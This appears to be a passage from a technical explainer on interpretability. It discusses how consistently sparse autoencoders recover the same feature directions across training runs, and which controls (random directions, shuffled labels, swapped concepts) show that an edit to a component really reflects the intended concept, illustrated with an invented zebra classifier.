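For Pythia-160M, 42% of the roughly 33,000 directions per SAE were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in an average run appeared in none of the other eight. The standard for a match was not strict, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart.

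Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more directions were active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU designs were more stable than TopK designs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of directions were shared. In Matena and Raffel's tests, NPEFF's components also became less stable as their number grew, but they measured average similarity, which is not comparable with these percentages.

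One of the unshared directions responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description predicted well where the direction would be active, so the unshared directions were not simply noise. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

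Each run may instead find a different part of a larger correct set. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this in two models that represent texts as lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

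These figures compare sizes and datasets rather than random starts, and they come from different models, so they do not contradict the 42%. If the theory is right, unshared features should mostly be rare. Paulo and Belrose found mixed evidence for this. The least active directions tended to appear in only one run and the most active in all nine, but many unshared directions were more active than the average shared one.

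Researchers can also make the runs agree more. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and colleagues improved TopK SAEs by training two at once and forcing them to align. Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced *Archetypal SAE* in 2025 to learn more stable dictionaries for large vision models.

Stability makes an edit easier to reproduce, but it does not show that the components are correct. Singular value decomposition returns the same terms every time, even when they mix concepts. Two SAEs forced to agree could likewise agree on the wrong directions. Fel and colleagues also proposed a test that bears on correctness. As Klotz and colleagues describe it, it uses collages of distinct objects and checks whether each type of object has a direction that becomes active when the object is present. Klotz and colleagues think such simple scenes may limit the evaluation of larger SAEs.

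### What a successful edit proves

Changing the stripes component should turn "horse" into "zebra", but many other changes do the same. This limits correction as a test of recovery, though it seems more practical. The invented classifier gives the dim zebra a margin of −0.5. The table shows the effect of moving the photograph's two activations by a distance of 1 in various directions.

| Change in outline and stripes | New margin | Prediction |
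|---|---|---|
| 0, +1 (more stripes) | 1.0 | Zebra |
| −1, 0 (less outline) | 0.5 | Zebra |
| +0.6, +0.8 (more of both) | 0.1 | Zebra |
| +1, 0 (more outline) | −1.5 | Horse |

Of all possible directions, 41% correct the classifier's error on this photograph. An engineer who mistook the third direction for "stripes" would see the error corrected and have no reason to doubt the name.

A correction is weak evidence that a component represents the intended concept if a wrong component would often produce one too. For example, say a component that represents stripes corrects an error 90% of the time, and one that merely accompanies stripes does so 70% of the time. If the engineer considers both equally likely beforehand, a success raises the probability of the first from 50% to only 56%. Controls are a way of finding tests that wrong components pass less often. If the second component passed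 a test only 10% of the time and the first still passed 90% of the time, a success would raise the probability of the first to 90%.

The most common control is a random direction of equal size, which is easy to beat in a network with many activations. With 768 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so a step just long enough to work along the stripes direction will almost never work along a random one. Beating random directions therefore shows that the choice of direction matters, but a direction for dry grass would probably beat them too. The control is still worth running, because on Waterbirds Vitry and colleagues got more than half of their gain in overall accuracy when they removed random concepts instead.

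Two steps of the same length can disturb a network to very different degrees. It is therefore fairer to scale each random step until it changes predictions on ordinary images as much as the real edit does, for example by the same average KL divergence.

Shuffled labels make a stronger control. The engineer keeps the same photographs, assigns the labels "striped" and "not striped" at random, and derives a direction and an edit in the same way as before. If the labels made no difference, the real edit would have a 1% chance of correcting more errors than all 99 shuffled versions. Such a result shows that the labels contributed information, but that information could be about dry grass rather than stripes if most of the striped animals stood in it.

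To separate the two, the engineer can swap concepts and apply the grass edit to the same errors. The results might look like this invented case, with 25 misclassified zebras in each group:

| Edit | Corrected zebras in dry grass | Corrected zebras in zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 18 | 17 |
| Dry grass | 16 | 2 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 3 | 3 |

In the first column, the stripes and grass edits perform about equally well, and both do much better than the shuffled labels. Only the zoo photographs, which have stripes but no grass, show that the stripes edit works through something other than grass. The comparison should also include photographs that the classifier already labels correctly, because an edit that makes "zebra" more likely in every photograph would also do well in both columns.

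These controls are most informative when researchers know the cause of the errors because they introduced it. Shah and colleagues introduced a blue square, but they edited existing filters instead of recovering components. Vitry and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST had both a known cause and recovered components.
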